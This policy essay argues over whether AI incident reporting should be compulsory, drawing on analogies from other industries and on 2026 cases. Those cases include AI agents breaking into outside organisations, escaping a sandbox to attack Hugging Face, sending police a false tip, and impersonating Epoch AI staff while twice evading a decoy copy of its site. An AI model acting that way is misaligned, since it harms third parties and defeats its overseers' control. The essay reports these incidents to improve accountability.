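The best numerical evidence for mandatory reporting comes from data breaches. According to a 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite, state laws that made companies report breaches to the attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%. The study suggests that companies may have taken more care because they would have to report a failure. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole, so the benefit of mandatory reporting depended partly on which breaches the law covered.

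Compulsory reporting works best for severe events that a company can easily recognise, such as a death or a crash with an injury. It works less well for near misses, which often only the people involved know about. In aviation, those people report because they are protected, but the rail system offered similar protection and few companies joined. Confidentiality is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

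None of these cases allows a clean comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aviation uses both, since airlines must report certain accidents while pilots volunteer near misses, so its safety record cannot be credited to either alone. Wei and Heim also chose industries with well-established reporting systems. Their sample therefore omits industries that tried reporting and gave it up, which probably makes incident reporting look more successful than it is.

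They doubt that AI companies would support a voluntary system as airlines have. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries, so the people who notice a failure may work in a hospital or a bank and have no contact with the developer. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a public authority.

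Calculating a failure rate requires figures on use as well as incident reports, and compulsory reporting does not always provide them. The FDA's device reports and NHTSA's crash order are compulsory, but neither collects figures on use. California's rules for testing driverless cars do, which is why Abraham and colleagues could use the California data to check a public database. An equivalent rule for agents would require developers to report the number of tasks as well as incidents.

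## Should reporting be compulsory

A rule that made developers report incidents would cost them money and could expose them to lawsuits. Governments therefore need a reason to compel reports when they could simply ask for them. The case for compulsion rests on four premises:

1. Developers know of failures that outsiders cannot see.
2. When disclosure is voluntary, companies leave out some serious failures.
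3. Reports lead to fixes beyond the company that had the failure.
4. The gain from compulsory reports exceeds the cost.

The argument for compulsory reporting depends on all four premises. A law would add only paperwork if companies already published every serious incident, and collecting the reports would be pointless if nobody acted on them.

### Failures that only the developer can see

During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incidents date from April. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity. They might never have learned of it if Anthropic had not told them.

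Arnold and Llerena expect the gap in knowledge to grow. Developers are usually the first to use their own models, and the models they run internally are often more capable than the ones they sell. They may also run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what the models can do. California's legislature relied on the same premise. The findings in its frontier AI law, SB 53, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to give the government and the public timely information (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

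Developers don't always know more than outsiders, however. Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its servers before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no record of what it does there.

A developer may also hold the evidence without looking at it. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, and Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this only in late September. A law that required companies to report only what they already knew would have produced no report until then. A reporting duty is therefore more useful if the company also has to monitor its models.

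### How far voluntary disclosure goes

Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from organisations that no law clearly required to publish anything. OpenAI released a technical report on the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's first announcement. Anthropic later disclosed the false visa applications and the police tip.

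Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds a case involving two much smaller organisations. In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI for answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the real one.

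Both organisations published accounts even though the agents harmed nobody. Trajectory admitted that there had been a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for testers: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

Neely sees a historical pattern of private standards preceding laws. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships would sink, and in 1894 fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices. Governments wrote such standards into law only decades later. Neely thinks the prospect that the other side would publish did more to discipline Trajectory and Epoch than any statute.

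Voluntary reports can also be much better than compulsory ones. OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' transcripts, while California's law would have required little more than a date and a short description. A company that has to file a minimal report might publish nothing else.

This is a good argument for letting companies publish early and in detail, but it does not show that they publish every serious incident. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. The historical examples also ended in legislation, so they support letting good practice develop before legislating more than they support having no law at all. A shipowner could not easily hide a lost ship from an insurer, but an agent's unnoticed break-in may leave evidence only in its developer's logs.

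Voluntary disclosures can come late. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip in early October and criticised the delay of roughly two months. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, about three months after the first. A legal deadline would not have helped while the company was unaware of the break-ins, but a duty to monitor might have.

Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI limited the dates and topics that outside investigators could cover. In August, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, asked Anthropic when it had learned of the break-ins, and whether it had found them only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to check. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs. Anthropic had promised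 further investigation and an independent review by METR, but a letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer.

Some of the disclosures came after someone else had found the problem. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that agents had breached, as well as from developers. Fear that a breached organisation will publish can push a developer to disclose only if that organisation knows about the breach, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know.

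Developers can also warn each other about risks privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. How the companies use the agreement is unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether it makes up for gaps in public disclosure.

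Auditors could estimate how many incidents a developer keeps out of the public record by searching a random sample of its logs. If they found 20 serious incidents and the developer had disclosed 5 of them, the best estimate would be that it discloses a quarter of its serious incidents. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but even at 49%, about half would go undisclosed.

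Until someone does this, the evidence for the premise has to come from companies' incentives and from other industries. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't, which punishes the most open companies. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Together with the delays and omissions of 2026, this evidence makes the premise likely, though the size of the gap is unknown.

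### Whether reports help anyone else

OpenAI's announcement in July is the best evidence from the AI industry that one company's report can help others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after the announcement, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. According to GovAI, the outside review of the attack also produced concrete lessons about what developers need to change.

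But OpenAI made that announcement to the public. If it had sent the same facts to California in confidence, Anthropic and Meta might not have learned of them. A duty to report to the government has the same effect only if the government passes the lessons on.

The contents of the reports are another weak point. Arnold and Llerena list questions that anyone trying to learn from the July attack would need to answer, including:

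- How hard was the sandbox to escape?
- Did the instructions put the agents under unusual pressure to succeed?
- How did the safeguards differ from those on public models?
- How long did OpenAI take to detect the attack and then to stop it?
- Had anyone seen similar behaviour before?

A short statement of what happened would answer few of these questions. A rival developer that learned only that "an agent escaped from a test" would not know which of its own controls to check.

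Compulsory reporting also requires officials who can read the reports and act on them. Arnold and Llerena argue that state agencies often lack the resources and expertise to deal with threats to national security, and that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed laws on independent assessors and auditors, which may help, but auditors' opinions will be of little use unless officials have time to follow them up.

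In Britain, Shaffer Shane recommended that the government's technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps starting with a pilot database for the most urgent gaps. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise lists government resources among the requirements for a compulsory regime.

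GovAI also notes that even the EU's rules, which are more demanding, do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share its lessons with the industry. Reports have led to recalls and design changes in other industries, but those industries had regulators or investigators who could find the cause. The third premise therefore holds only if a reporting law also provides for detailed reports, competent staff, investigations and a way to share the results.

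### The burden of reporting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that overly broad reporting duties could burden developers, produce low-value information and expose companies to lawsuits (*Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, on the legal services site Legal.io). Not all free-market groups agree. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

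Whether compulsory reporting is worth its cost depends heavily on the number of reports. As a rough estimate, if each report takes 100 hours of work at $200 an hour, it costs $20,000, and a thousand reports a year cost $20 million. To justify that cost, they would have to cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points. Ten reports a year would have to cut it by only 0.02 points. This estimate leaves out lawsuits and officials' time, but it supports Thierer's point that useless reports can make an otherwise worthwhile duty wasteful.

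The cost of reporting is different from the cost of making models safer, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Those safeguards include stronger security during training and testing, which a company may need whether or not it has to write reports. A duty to monitor models does add costs, because monitoring takes engineers and computing power.

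Regulators could reduce the burden by dividing incidents into tiers. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposes compelling reports only of high-impact events that involve deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Companies could report lesser failures and near misses voluntarily. But the attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen in the voluntary tier, so OpenAI could lawfully have kept it from the government.

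Arnold and Llerena prefer to require a light report for a wide range of events and a thorough one for a narrower range. A company still trying to stop an incident could send a simple notice first and explain later. Varying the detail loses less accountability than leaving out whole categories of events, provided that officials can demand more when a short notice looks worrying.

Periodic reports may suit events that need no urgent response. METR has argued that regular reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a model's release. But with quarterly reports, officials could wait three months to hear about an incident, and the AI agent involved could repeat its mistake in the meantime. Periodic reports are therefore unsuitable for any incident that has affected someone outside the company, since that person may need to act at once.

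### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information, which tempts companies to keep their reports vague.

Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society replies that taking part in a reporting system can reduce a company's legal risk. A company that learned from reported incidents and improved its systems has evidence that it took reasonable care. This would help careful companies, but it would give little protection to one whose report shows that it ignored a warning, and others might learn most from such reports.

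IAPS and GovAI both suggest safe harbours. IAPS wants to protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, and GovAI would test such arrangements in pilot schemes. Their effect on accountability depends on exactly what the law protects. Suppose an agent sends the police a false tip and they raid the wrong house. In its incident report, the developer admits that its engineers had seen the agent send a false tip a month earlier and had left it running.

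- Under a broad safe harbour, which bars claims over any reported incident, the family in the house could not sue. The developer could escape liability for carelessness just by filing a form.
- Under a narrow safe harbour, which protects only the report, the family could not use it in court. They could still demand the logs and question the engineers.

The narrow version is much fairer to victims, but it reassures companies less because the family's lawyers could use a published report to work out where to look for evidence. A government could make it more attractive to companies, without taking away victims' rights, by reducing fines for prompt, complete reports. It would keep full penalties for companies that hide an incident or fail to fix the cause.

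For voluntary systems, IAPS suggests a kind of bond. Developers would pay it before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. This would give them a financial reason to keep reporting without weakening anyone's right to sue. But the most secretive companies could decline to join.

### The incentive not to look

Compulsory reporting can discourage companies from looking for failures. Suppose finding a fault early saves a developer $2 million in repairs, but reporting it costs $3 million in legal fees and lost business. The developer is $1 million better off if it never looks. Arnold and Llerena describe a version of this problem in which the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, companies gain by doing it badly or not at all. Matias and Zhang likewise think New York's law gives some organisations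 an incentive to avoid reporting.

A government can respond with a safe harbour that lowers the cost of reporting. In the example, reducing that cost to $1 million would make looking for incidents worthwhile again. A law could also require companies to monitor their models, and penalise a company that missed an incident because it had no working monitor. This would hold companies more accountable than a safe harbour would, but inspectors would have to check the monitors.

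Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. Officials who saw a combined figure of 40 escapes across five developers would learn that sandboxes are a common weakness, but they would not know if one developer was responsible for 36 of the escapes and could not ask that developer what it had done about them. An independent body could hold the names and release them to the regulator if a company failed to fix a repeated fault, but companies might then trust the scheme less.

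### Reports that reveal weaknesses

A detailed account of how an agent escaped a sandbox could help an attacker break into similar systems. A government database of such accounts would also be a valuable target for thieves, particularly if it included unrepaired flaws.

Confidentiality is the obvious remedy, and Arnold and Llerena consider clear rules on it essential if companies are to share trade secrets. But it considerably weakens accountability, because the public can't judge whether the company told the truth or whether the regulator acted. It also limits public discussion, which was useful after the July attack, when outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, quickly raised questions that helped people understand the event.

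The best compromise is to keep dangerous details secret only while they are dangerous. Officials could immediately warn companies that use the same vulnerable software, wait for them to repair it, and then publish the report with any remaining secrets removed. A publication deadline would stop a company from delaying the repair to keep an embarrassing incident quiet. For weaknesses in the model itself, which may take much longer to repair, officials could publish what the model did but withhold the instructions for reproducing it.

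With these remedies, the fourth premise is plausible for serious incidents, because they are few and others can learn a great deal from them. It is harder to defend if the duty includes describing every minor failure in detail. The main proposals disagree about near misses, which fall between these extremes.

### Near misses

GovAI would make reports of near misses compulsory, while The Future Society would keep them voluntary. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are about 300 times as frequent as events that cause harm, so a developer with three harmful incidents a year might have 900 near misses. If each report took ten hours, describing them all would take 9,000 hours, or the work of about five full-time employees. The largest developers could easily spare five people, but a start-up with 20 employees would need a quarter of its workforce.

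Aviation relies on voluntary reports of near misses, but an AI agent's developer holds logs of the agent's actions. A law can require the developer to search those logs for near misses, and an auditor can check a sample for any the developer left out. This makes compulsory reporting more practical for agents than for pilots, although the developer still has to judge which events came close to causing harm.

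A law could also reduce judgement and paperwork. If an agent got past a control, the developer would report the event individually, whether or not it caused harm. If the control blocked the agent, the developer would only add the attempt to a monthly count, reported alongside the number of tasks. Officials would not receive the details of blocked attempts, but could ask for the logs if the count rose sharply.

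Three events from 2026 show how much the choice of rule matters. The table compares the two proposals with a narrower duty that OpenAI supports, which requires a developer to notify any organisation its models have broken into.

| Event | The Future Society's tiers | OpenAI's duty to notify victims | GovAI's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
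| Twenty false visa applications | Voluntary | Probably voluntary | Probably compulsory |
| Attempted attack on Epoch AI's website | Voluntary | Probably voluntary | Compulsory only if the duty covers outside testers |

### Two designs for a complete system

GovAI makes seven recommendations for the laws in the EU and the US states. Each of them answers a weakness that came to light in 2026:

| Recommendation | Weakness |
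|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near misses | OpenAI's agents reached the internet weeks before the attack, and no law clearly required a report |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover tests before release |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the limits of the outside review |
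| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI's staff erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt a server |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | A candid report can help someone sue the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers may never learn what went wrong |

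The recommendations on investigations, preserved data and shared lessons correct the flaw in the third premise, but they need people who can carry them out. Few organisations could have done what METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. If governments make such investigations compulsory without training more investigators, developers may end up choosing from very few reviewers, whom they already know.

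CSET addresses a different problem, that no single channel catches every kind of incident. It proposes compulsory reports from organisations the law covers, voluntary reports from other individuals and groups, and "citizen reports" from the public, journalists and watchdogs. If a hospital used an AI system to decide which patients to see first, the system's provider would have to report a death the system caused. A nurse who kept correcting the system's mistakes could report them voluntarily, and a patient who noticed that it ranked people with poor English lower could file a citizen report.

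Under this "federated" proposal, a central authority would set minimum requirements and other agencies would adapt them to their own fields. A common form would let analysts combine the hospital's reports with those from banks or airlines. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents and recommend improvements, as transport accident boards do. They suggest collecting some technical data automatically, which would cut the cost of reporting and give companies less control over how incidents are described.

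Such a system would capture more incidents than GovAI's, because people outside the developer could report too. But it would also receive many duplicates and complaints unrelated to AI, which someone would have to sort. A government could combine the two designs, using CSET's channels to gather reports and GovAI's rules to determine what frontier developers must report, preserve and fix.

### Incidents beyond the frontier developers

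The failed attack on Epoch's website shows a limit of any law that covers only frontier developers. Trajectory Labs ran the agents, so the companies that trained the models may not have known about the attack. Neely observes that no regulator had the power to ask Trajectory for a report.

Open models widen the gap. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. They add that people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

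One proposal is to base legal requirements on how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and what tools it can control, rather than on the computing power used to train it. A small model that can move money between bank accounts would then matter more than a large one that only summarises documents. The proposal would also extend reporting across the supply chain, from the developer of a model to the company that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent.

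OpenAI instead argues, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), that frontier safety rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. This would spare start-ups the cost of compliance, but it would also exempt Trajectory and anyone who adapts an open model. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation.

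Requiring every business that uses an agent to report incidents would cover thousands of companies that have never investigated an AI failure. Matias and Zhang accept that reporting has to become cheaper, and that there are no standards yet for incident reports or for the analysis that follows. They also call for strong rules on conflicts of interest. A reasonable start would be to require a short online form for any incident that affects someone outside the company, and a full report only on request. Small companies would be less accountable than large ones, but the authorities would know which companies to contact for more information.

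### What OpenAI and California want to change

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

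In September, Lehane wrote that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules. These would include prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model bypasses without permission, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys the organisation's systems or confidential information. The notice would alert victims that had not noticed the break-in, but because it would go to the victim, a government that relied on it alone would not see the pattern across companies. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but says it is still working out which ones.

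That definition may take a long time to settle. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies have to report.

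Some observers doubt OpenAI's motives. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could help the company keep its lead, because competitors may be less able to afford them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's proposal to exempt start-ups only weakens this suspicion, since a rival that grew large enough to compete would lose the exemption. The narrow definition is a better reason for caution, because it covers the incident that had already embarrassed OpenAI but would probably leave out an agent that deceived its own developer or filed false forms with a government.

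California's November recommendations go further. The Governor wants to expand incident reporting and require companies to have verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would let officials act on an urgent report, but they would need enough technical detail within hours, rather than a short statement after 15 days, to decide whether a shutdown was justified.

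Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. If legislators want reports to arrive before anyone gets hurt, they will have to drop the requirement of death, injury or mass damage for at least some events. They will also have to pay for staff who can read a log and tell other developers what to fix.
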